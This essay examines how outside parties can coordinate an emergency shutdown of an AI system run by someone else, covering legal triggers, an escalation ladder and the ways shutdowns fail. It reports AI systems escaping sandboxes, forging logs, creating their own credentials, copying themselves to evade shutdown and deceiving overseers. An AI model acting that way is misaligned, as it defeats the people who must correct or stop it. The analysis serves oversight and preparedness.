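# When should outsiders act together to stop a dangerous AI system run by someone else?

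## What does it mean to act against an AI system that someone else runs?

Whoever operates an AI system normally decides when to turn it off. But sometimes a system is seriously harming other people and its operator cannot or will not turn it off. Others may then have some of the means to stop it: the company that trained the model, the company that rents out the computers, the network that carries the traffic, or a government with power over any of them. There is little law on when they may use those means. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully set out how several parties should coordinate a stop.

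Suppose a small security firm sells the services of an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own with software tools. The agent looks for weaknesses in clients' networks. One Saturday it starts breaking into the networks of hospitals that aren't the firm's clients. The firm's only engineer on duty finds that the agent has changed the passwords. The owner, reached by phone, thinks the hospitals are exaggerating and wants to wait until Monday.

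Three other companies could intervene. The developer of the model can close the firm's account, but the agent has already installed a second, freely downloadable model on rented machines and would keep running on it. The cloud company can switch off those machines, but this would also shut down a pharmacy's ordering system that the firm hosts on the same account. A network provider can block the traffic to the hospitals until the agent finds another route. The cloud company also sells its own security agent and would gain if the firm collapsed.

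*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the conditions for such an intervention. Someone has to observe the activity and identify its source, and the people responding need effective authority and a way to interrupt the relevant components without stopping essential functions. None of the three companies meets all of these conditions alone. Together they might stop the agent, but they would probably shut down the pharmacy too.

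### The terms

The security firm is the *deployer*, meaning the person, firm or state that runs an AI system or offers it to others. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the underlying model. The developer is often also the deployer, but here it is a different company. An *outsider* is anyone other than the deployer who could restrict or stop the system, so the developer is an outsider here. *Emergency action* is a fast, temporary restriction or shutdown that outsiders impose without the deployer's consent. The pharmacy's loss is *collateral harm*, which is harm the action does to people and services other than its target.

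European law uses "deployer" more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which gives the EU AI Act's definitions, limits the term to those who use a system under their own authority and excludes personal, non-professional use. A company that sells a system under its own name is a "provider" instead. These distinctions make sense for allocating paperwork and duties, but in an emergency they would leave out a hobbyist whose agent is attacking hospitals, so the broader meaning is more useful here.

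*Loss of control* is harder to define. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, applies the term when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Lieu introduced in July, uses a much looser one, which covers any system that pursues, outside structured testing, a goal its developer or operator did not intend. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares existing definitions and finds no common one.

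The choice of definition matters to outsiders. Under the strictest definition, they may have little left to do by the time the term applies. Under the loosest, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out, a chatbot that gets round a guardrail has technically escaped control, and nobody would want a cloud company to shut it down over that. The RAND wording, without the clause about catastrophe, fits best: human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system. It leaves open how serious the situation is and whether outsiders can still help.

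*Signals in the Noise* also describes a separate severity scale from the safety lab Apollo Research. "Deviation" covers harm below the level of national consequences, "bounded" loss of control covers severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. Outsiders have the most to offer when loss of control is bounded.

Some emergencies involve no loss of control at all. A criminal whose agent does exactly as it is told has perfect control of it.

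### Stops that raise a different question

A firm that shuts down its own model doesn't have to overrule anyone. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI paused one of its unreleased models after it escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Stopping a model may be technically hard even for its owner, but the owner's right to do so is not in doubt.

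Much of what legislators call a kill switch is a legal order to do the same thing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or restrict its system. The Act would cover only companies that operate the technology, offer it to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The small security firm earns far less than that. The model's developer would be covered if it is large enough, but a company that only rents out machines or carries traffic would not.

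Pausing AI development is also a separate matter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier AI, uses "off switch" to mean an international ability to monitor and restrict AI development, which is much broader than a shutdown command. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), humanity would then probably use that ability for a long-term halt. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for a capacity to pace development, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints on capability. Perez observes that these proposals leave unresolved how to stop a system already in operation.

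Ordinary regulation is another way to act against a system, but it mostly comes after the harm. Perez had two language models code reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and kept 1,213 incidents for analysis. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system before the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the child had already been hit.

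Of the 241 incidents that ended in a stop, agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and infrastructure providers cut off service in 34. Authorities and infrastructure companies were therefore responsible for a little over half of the stops, so outside intervention is not unusual. It is possible, though, that few of these interventions were quick or coordinated. The database also includes only reported failures, so it probably misses stops that worked without attracting attention.

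### Four kinds of deployer

The right response depends heavily on who is at the other end.

Some deployers want the system stopped but have lost the ability to stop it, or have not yet noticed that they need to. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own infrastructure by the time the two companies' teams made contact. OpenAI later deactivated the research prototype involved. A deployer like this would readily consent to outsiders stopping the system, so the main difficulties are acting quickly and getting enough information.

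What outsiders should do also depends on why control failed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, as when many systems interact too fast for people to follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which the system works to undermine human control. Accidental loss calls for something like a circuit breaker, while adversarial loss calls for responses that escalate. An adversarial system may also corrupt the evidence its deployer relies on, so the deployer's sincere claim to have turned it off doesn't prove that it is off.

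A negligent deployer is one who could act but doesn't, such as the owner who wants to wait until Monday or a firm that profits from keeping the system running. Among the 972 incidents that nobody stopped, Perez found 340 in which someone had a means of stopping the system but didn't use it, though not all of these were cases of negligence. A warning with a short deadline has a fair chance of getting a negligent deployer to act, and outsiders lose little by trying it if the danger leaves time.

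Warning a malicious deployer is a mistake because it gives them time to move the system elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to attack around thirty organisations. Anthropic still hosted the model and could see the misuse. But an attacker who has a copy of the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, can run it on any suitable machine, and the developer has nothing to switch off. Outsiders would have to target the machines or their connections, preferably all at once.

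The last kind of operator is a state that considers its deployment legitimate. It may not be breaking any of its own laws, and the companies best placed to intervene may have to obey its orders. No court can enforce a ruling on both sides, and trying to stop the system by force may look like an act of war.

People responding to a dangerous system may not know which of these categories its deployer belongs to. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced them to itself only four days later. Until then, the deployer could have been any of the four kinds. A first response therefore has to be defensible for all four, which favours cutting the system off from its victims over destroying it.

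Sometimes the outsider and the operator disagree about whether the operator has been careless. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing national security. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Anthropic was neither absent nor malicious, and it did not accept that it had been careless.

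### Belfield's rival deployment problem

The case of the state has the most developed theory. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, named it the "rival AI deployment problem". The problem is what an actor can do when it has highly convincing evidence of a more than 75% chance that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears that this would threaten its values or interests.

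A state can acquiesce, which avoids a conflict but means accepting whatever the rival does, including taking poor safety precautions, misusing the system, or locking in one set of values. Great powers seldom do this, though Belfield finds some precedents. The Soviet Union accepted its own end without a major war, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

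Outsiders can seek an agreement before deployment. The agreement Belfield has in mind would bar anyone from deploying the system until it is provably aligned, meaning that it can be shown to pursue the goals its makers intend. The parties would also agree on some of the ways the winner will use it. Each side would have to check that the other was complying, for instance by tracking its computing power and specialist staff.

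A state can also threaten coercion, from sanctions to clandestine operations to military strikes. This option is attractive because a state can use it alone. Belfield expects coercion to delay a determined rival more often than it prevents deployment, and to risk unintended escalation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later defended a strategy built on the threat of sabotage.

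Four assumptions hold the model together:

- Advanced AI arrives suddenly, as a single system.
- States are the key players.
- Some states would see a rival's deployment as a threat.
- They know, with high confidence, how far along the rival's programme is.

Belfield is not firmly committed to the first two. Gradual progress and many distributed systems seem more plausible to him, but he adopts the sudden version because it makes the tensions sharper. He also concedes that states have often been wrong about each other's weapons. The Soviet Union built its bomb sooner than the United States expected, and in the late 1950s the United States greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviets had.

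Belfield argues for agreement mainly by ruling out the alternatives, since acquiescence is unlikely and coercion could be catastrophic. He also has positive reasons. Almost nobody wants a misaligned system, so all sides should support the agreement's first clause, and arms control has already produced more intrusive inspections than one might expect. Even so, he calls agreement only the "least-bad option" and doubts that states can reassure one another well enough to make it hold. It is also unclear why the leading state would sign. The obvious answer is that other states would threaten it if it refused, but that is a form of coercion, and Belfield himself allows that very careful threats might push states back to negotiations.

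Belfield's model differs from the Saturday-night case in several ways. His actor has two years to negotiate, while the hospitals have hours. His rival is a known government with a known programme, whereas Hugging Face faced an anonymous intruder. When the system is already running, perhaps in several copies, there is also no single moment of deployment to bargain over. Finally, his model has one actor facing one rival, but in Perez's account of agentic AI, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system.

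The three options hold up better than the model. Outsiders of any kind can let the system run, agree in advance on who will stop what, or try to force a stop when the crisis comes. Belfield prefers the second option, and the case for it looks stronger for companies than for states, since companies can write the terms into contracts and have a court enforce them. One advance arrangement he suggests is an international version of the locks that require two people to release a nuclear weapon, with two states each able to block or halt certain uses of the other's AI. The deployer would then have consented to the stop before anyone needed it.

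### Three tests

Without such consent, outsiders need some other justification for overriding the deployer. Meeting three requirements might provide one. Each requirement draws on existing law, drafts or arguments, but no accepted standard combines them, and the combination still has to be tested against the evidence.

Under the *coalition test*, no one acts until enough independent actors, including some with opposed interests, agree. This requirement answers the objection that a single outsider may be wrong about the danger.

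The *shared-interest test* requires that the action serve an interest shared by the coalition and the people affected, not a member's private gain. It addresses the suspicion that companies shutting down another company's product are a cartel with a plausible pretext. The cloud company with its own security agent would have to dispel that suspicion.

A *limited mandate* lets outsiders act only to end a stated danger, limits how and for how long they may act, and requires a later review. It is meant to address the fear that emergency powers will outlast the emergency or spread to other uses. Anthropic made a related demand in June 2026, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

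## Which outsiders can stop a running AI system, and how?

Even a coalition that meets all three tests can't stop an AI system unless some of its members can reach it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a company can turn off individual servers, but there is "no single plug to pull" for a powerful system because it runs across many of them.

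Different organisations hold partial switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), November 2026) sorts them by *intervention level*, the layer at which someone can stop a system. The levels run from chips and power to software and communications links. Each has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control over the switch, which need not be the company that built or owns the AI.

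Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, put the options in order of escalation, as a ladder with six rungs:

1. The developer or deployer detects and monitors the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network or cancels its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility.
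5. Authorities compel the companies that carry internet traffic, or the operator of the building, to disconnect it.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity.

The ladder runs only roughly from precise to crude, because most levels offer both kinds of measure. A network provider can block one address or thousands, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. When Anthropic withdrew two models from all their users in June 2026, it probably disrupted far more people than an operator would by unplugging one customer's machines, even though the operator is nearer the crude end of the ladder. A coalition that wants to limit collateral harm has to consider the specific measure as well as its level.

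### The Brown example

Colgan and colleagues try out the ladder on a fairly undramatic case. They leave aside threats to civilisation, because officials facing one might quickly disregard legal obstacles.

In their example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which *fine-tunes* it (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on capacity leased in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments presented as consulting fees. The firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent has been supplying false logs.

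So detection has already failed inside the firm, and the first warning will have to come from somebody else.

### Accounts and credentials

The narrowest way to stop an agent is to take away its access. An agent gets into other systems with credentials, such as passwords, keys and accounts, and whoever issued them can usually cancel them almost at once. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent its own identity on the cloud platform. An administrator can then withdraw one agent's access and leave the others working.

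People can only cancel credentials they know about. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. In the Brown example, the agent has created further credentials for itself, and nobody has a complete list. The cloud provider or the developer could cancel some of them and wrongly conclude that the agent was locked out.

Stopping the agent's own software is not always enough either. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. Different companies may run the model and the agent, so even this narrow measure can require two companies to act.

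### The model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers is better placed than any other outsider to stop a system that uses it. The developer can close a single customer's account without finding out where that customer is. Feldgoise and colleagues list such restrictions among the ways to block a malicious customer of a commercial model.

In the Brown example, however, the developer cannot switch off the fine-tuned agent. Its licence covers what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the machines. By contrast, the security firm whose agent attacked hospitals on a Saturday night reached the original model through an account that the developer could close. Whether a developer can help in an emergency therefore depends partly on a commercial decision it made long before. It could refuse to license a model unless it keeps some way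 to stop the model, though customers may pay for private deployment precisely to avoid that.

Closing one account does little collateral harm, but withdrawing a model from everyone can do a lot. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that this could disrupt businesses' workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few frontier models. Both men's companies sell security products, which gives them some reason to stress the danger, but it's hard to see how a business built around one model could avoid the disruption.

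The campaign group ControlAI points out in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system may need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. The shutdown itself might then take a minute.

### The machines

In the Brown example, the data centre's operator is the first outsider with a switch that would probably work. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, explains in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* how simple this can be: "You literally unplug a cable." Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) agree in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down a system is relatively straightforward as long as it stays inside data centres. They work at MIRI and wrote mainly about halting AI development, but they also graded the readiness of the technology that a shutdown would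 need. They gave restrictions at the data-centre level their top grade, which means there is no technological hurdle.

If the operator knows which machines are involved, it can disconnect the firm's machines without affecting the other tenants. Otherwise, it may have to shut down a larger part of the building, including everything other companies run there.

This step fails when the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. The operator may well be unwilling, because the firm is a paying customer that sincerely believes its agent is behaving normally and has logs that appear to prove it. If the accusation is false, the operator will have cut off a customer for nothing and may face a claim for damages.

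Some engineers would like to build the off switch into the chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could be designed to stop working unless it regularly received a "keep-alive" message from the authorities. The authorities would then not need to persuade an operator. But whoever controlled the message would have power over every chip that depended on it, and a fault in the signal could stop hospitals' computers as well as those running a rogue agent.

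A hardware switch that outsiders could use against an unwilling owner is also some way off. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled controls their lowest grade, for technology without working prototypes. Nvidia launched Sentry, a hardware-level tool meant to monitor and quarantine agents, in September 2026, but it does much less than such a switch would. The Indian Express (2026) reports that changes to chip designs could take years, and that hackers might take over a kill switch and use it themselves.

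### The network

Outsiders who cannot stop the machines can try to cut off their network connections. Blocking a single address is quick and harms few other people, but it leaves every other route open. To isolate the machines completely, authorities would have to reach the companies that carry the traffic, the exchanges where those companies' networks meet, and the operator of the building. Colgan and colleagues expect this to be difficult because missing a single route could defeat the effort. They also consider the available legal powers ill-suited, untested, or both.

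The building's operator is again the most useful ally, because it can cut the firm's connections where they leave the building. That should be much easier than blocking each route across the internet. If the operator cooperates, nobody needs to compel the others.

Colgan and colleagues leave one group of outsiders off the ladder, the few hundred organisations that the agent has broken into. Each of them can block the agent on its own network without anyone's permission, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security gives IT Brew's readers similar advice, to control their own agents and use familiar defences to keep out everyone else's. The victims don't have to justify overriding the deployer, because a hospital that removes an intruder from its own systems isn't overriding anyone. But each victim protects only itself, and in the Brown example the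 agent adapts faster than the defenders do. A small clinic may not know that it has an intruder until a larger victim shares what it has found.

### The electricity supply

Cutting the power is among the least reliable ways to stop an AI system in a data centre, though it is the most familiar. Power can be cut quickly, but data centres can switch to backup power. When a transmission line failed in northern Virginia on the morning of 22 July 2026, protective equipment isolated it within a twentieth of a second, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation to the regional grid operator, PJM. The disturbance led data centres using about 3,800 megawatts to switch to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM had seen. They returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

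Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running without the grid, and Virginia has had several such incidents. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about forty data centres there switched to backup at the same time in February 2025. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.

These events show how readily backup power takes over, but not how long it would last under a deliberate cut. In July 2026, the grid was still supplying the data centres when their own equipment disconnected them. A substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025 is a better guide to duration. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing the state's environment agency, reports that data centres there used backup power for several days. That would be plenty of time for an agent that can do serious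 harm in hours.

A utility cannot stop an off-grid data centre by disconnecting it, and some new data centres will barely need the grid. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Occam Edge tracks twelve projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. A much smaller off-grid site in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and kept running on diesel generators.

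Cutting off a whole cluster of data centres would also endanger the grid. In the July event, the loss of the first 2,970 megawatts of demand raised the voltage, which caused about 1,100 more to disconnect roughly a minute later. Power Magazine reports no effect on the grid's overall reliability, but operators had to act quickly. Disconnecting a single building would be much less of a problem for the grid, but it could still be a problem for the building's other tenants.

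To stop the computers, someone has to turn off the backup generators as well as the grid connection. The data-centre operator is best placed to do that, but could turn off the firm's machines directly instead. Cutting the grid supply mainly adds pressure on an operator who refuses to turn them off, and it takes time to work.

### Why the courts matter

US law makes it even harder to stop an AI system by cutting its power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if a system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, let alone one whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away.

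The US government has emergency powers over electricity, but they are meant to keep power available. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). This was a sensible way to relieve the grid, but it would not stop an AI system, because the computers would keep running on the generators.

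If private firms don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown and call a grid cutoff "at best a weak backstop". This seems right for the case they describe. A judge can order the data-centre operator to turn off particular machines, and the operator controls both the switch and the generators that could keep the machines running after a grid cutoff. Courts have already ordered technical takedowns of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

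Heatmap notes that a court order might eventually lead to disconnection, but the process could be slow enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere first. A court also cannot directly enforce its order against machines abroad, and Colgan and colleagues list computing power outside US jurisdiction among the reasons a grid cutoff might fail.

An order must also name a target, and failure to find the machines is one of the five failure modes that the Brown paper identifies. The others include backup power and legal and institutional uncertainties. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could train it. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a system by its internet address, but acknowledge that tracking one down could be very difficult or effectively impossible.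 They consider it feasible now to track shipments of AI chips, but give their lowest grade to the technology for chips to verify their own location remotely. Even a perfect register of chip locations would not show which chips were running the agent.

The Brown example makes the favorable assumption that people can identify the hardware, but its assumptions about the people who have to act are less favorable. The lower rungs might fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, the system's own credentials and monitoring have been compromised, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control is gone. An adversarial system could cause all four failures by deceiving or pressuring the people responsible, so Colgan and colleagues warn against treating a combination of them as an unlikely coincidence. This is a strong reason for outsiders to have sources of information and means of communication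 that don't pass through the deployer.

They also find that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out that decision. In the Brown example, a minister with undisputed authority to stop the agent would still need to find the right building, reach its operator on a weekend and deal with the generators.

### Copies

Stopping one set of machines won't stop the system if there are copies elsewhere, because shutting down one computer has no effect on model weights stored on another. If the developer has released the weights openly, anyone may have downloaded them, usually legally, and there is no complete list of who has, so outsiders cannot shut down every copy.

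Colgan and colleagues accept this limit. Their analysis covers agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and they note that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. They write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Vermeer similarly told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but that intervening globally would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

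Outsiders can sometimes stop a dangerous operation even when it uses an openly released model. Most copies of the model may be doing harmless work, so outsiders need to stop only the particular operation causing the emergency, which has its own machines, stolen credentials and access to other people's networks. If the agent has nowhere else to run, taking away its machines ends that operation even though the weights remain available. Someone could start a new one, but would have to rebuild much of what the first had acquired. Shutting down a host is futile when the agent is already running elsewhere or a determined person is ready to restart it.

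More outsiders can help once copies of the system have spread. Barnett and colleagues propose that cloud providers, online financial services and websites that sell freelance work should check their customers' identities, which would make it harder for a rogue system to acquire resources. They also want circuit breakers on stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one place does not cascade. In the Brown example, a bank that froze the consulting fees could leave the agent with less money to rent machines, though this would not stop it.

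For a system that has spread across personal computers, they raise some desperate possibilities for further research, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyber weapons. They say it is unclear whether stopping such a system is feasible. These measures could easily do more harm than the system itself. When regaining control is impossible, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* instead recommends investing immediately in resilience and reducing what the system can attack.

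Prevention is far easier. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting the open release of dangerous models, and they think protecting weights from theft is achievable with significant effort. Neither measure can retrieve weights that people already have.

### Choosing a measure

Feldgoise and colleagues offer four questions for matching an incident to the right intervention:

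- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will stop it?
- Who owns that measure, and how can others contact them?
- How will people evaluate the intervention and verify that it worked?

In the Brown example, if investigators can trace the agent's traffic to the firm's leased machines, the least disruptive effective measure is probably for the data-centre operator to disconnect those machines from the network. This spares the other tenants and preserves the machines for investigators. Cancelling the agent's credentials alone would be less disruptive, but it might not stop the agent, because nobody knows how many credentials it has. The victims should also block the agent's access to their own systems at the same time, in case a copy is running somewhere else.

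CSET rightly calls for the least disruptive measure that will actually *halt* the incident. This should not mean trying the mildest measure first and working upwards, because each failed attempt takes time and may warn a malicious deployer that a stronger one is coming. For an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, the least disruptive measure that works may be a broader combination that several companies have to coordinate.

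Outsiders may fail to stop a system simply because they cannot reach the right person. The data-centre operator needs someone on duty who can receive the warning, check that it is genuine and disconnect a customer without waiting for a board meeting. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

A shutdown is hardest to verify when outsiders are needed most. The firm's logs were false before the shutdown, so outsiders cannot rely on them to confirm that it worked. The hospitals and utilities can check whether the intrusions have stopped, and the network provider can check whether the traffic has stopped. Even after a successful shutdown, people may have to deal with actions the system has already taken. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping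 the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone still has to call the bank.

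## How much danger, on what evidence, should trigger action?

The data-centre operator in the Brown example could disconnect the agent's machines in minutes, but would first have to decide whether to believe an accusation against a paying customer. A *trigger* is an event or threshold that justifies starting emergency action. Legislators have proposed triggers for government orders, but outsiders in general have no agreed trigger for shutting down someone else's AI system. The most carefully developed criteria are for the milder step of bringing in other countries after an incident.

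### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, started from 27 possible considerations and kept those that recur in the rules for fields such as public health, finance and cybersecurity. An assessor works through the resulting eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident? The assessor also records how confident the answer is.
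2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as some do for military uses?
3. Did AI help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of the system? Any of these means immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a single incident.
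5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two levels of a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should get information or help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Unless an immediate trigger applies, an incident normally has to be both severe and spreading across borders to reach "escalate". Near misses become alerts, as do incidents that matter across borders but are not severe.

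Gomez and colleagues chose to leave out intent. People can rarely establish it in the first hours, and the World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks apply whether they are natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent suits outsiders, who may not know at first what kind of deployer they face.

### The test on ten incidents

The team then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking what evidence people would have had at different times. They also varied the details to see when the outcome would change.

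Five incidents reached "escalate". The Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code escalated through the immediate triggers. Two others were Russian operations. One used AI to produce fake news articles, and the other planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data. The last two were the sexualised images users made with Grok and psychological harm among chatbot users. A single image or conversation rarely did enough damage to count as severe, so these two escalated only because the fourth criterion let the assessors add the cases together.

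Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

The remaining three were discards:

- Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, but nobody confirmed that AI had played a part.
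- Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets fell under the military exclusion.
- OpenAI had allegedly flagged a user's violent conversations without alerting the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. AI might have helped to detect the danger, but it was not a cause.

Turning off an AI system would probably not have prevented the ricin plot or the shooting, so it would make sense to exclude those cases when deciding on emergency action too. The military exclusion is different because it reflects a legal carve-out, which doesn't help an outsider judge how dangerous the system is.

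The test is useful, but it is not strong evidence that the criteria work. The same team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged differently. The assessors also escalated both the Grok images and the psychological harm, although neither reached "severe" in any single category by the scale's own descriptions. Both scored one level lower in several categories, but the scale has no method for combining scores across categories, so the assessors must have relied partly on their own sense of the total.

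A bigger gap for outsiders is that the loss-of-control trigger, which matters most to them, was barely tested. The only incident in that category was the coding agent's attack on the maintainer, which was unpleasant but not an emergency.

### Why confirmed harm comes too late

Gomez and colleagues make their best argument against triggers that require confirmed harm. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights. The developer may notice the theft the same day, but any harm will happen on somebody else's machines, perhaps months later, where the developer can't see it. The victims won't know about the theft. If the developer has to wait for proof of harm before telling anyone, the copies will have spread too far to recover.

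They give three conditions that together justify escalating before any harm:

- There is little time in which to intervene.
- Severe and irreversible harm is highly probable if nobody acts.
- No single party can see both how the danger is developing and the harm that results.

The agent attacking hospitals on a Saturday night would probably meet all three conditions. Patients could die before Monday. The hospitals can see the intrusions and the developer can see some of the agent's instructions, but neither can see both.

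This argument only supports *telling* people. Forcible shutdown needs a higher bar than the eight criteria provide. An unnecessary international alert wastes officials' time and may embarrass a company, whereas an unnecessary shutdown closes the pharmacy and perhaps many other businesses. "The developer has lost control" may therefore be enough reason to call another government, but without further detail it is a poor reason to cut power to a building.

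Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that even good triggers fail if the people who have to apply them lack the data or definitions they need to tell when a trigger has occurred.

### What the reporting laws require

Existing laws set thresholds for a still milder step, reporting an incident to the authorities, and most of those thresholds require harm.

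California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which limits its use as a trigger for acting before harm.

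Few events trigger action under California's SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The theft of model weights doesn't count until it has caused harm. This was a deliberate choice, since a California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. Gomez and colleagues found only one SB 53 trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

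The EU AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk systems (Article 73) and general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55), according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The Article 55 duty is to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Gomez and colleagues read all four kinds of serious incident as requiring harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. There is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in ways nobody intended but does no demonstrable harm.

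Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the organisation of even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new kinds of influenza that spread among people. This duty applies even if nobody has died, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of how many people will.

This model is attractive for AI, and the third of the eight criteria copies it. But while a laboratory can test for smallpox, there is no equivalent test for loss of control, and experts disagree about what would count as a positive result, as the earlier definitions of the term show. An "always notify" list for AI would therefore work best with events an engineer can recognise, such as an agent reaching a network its developer had closed to it.

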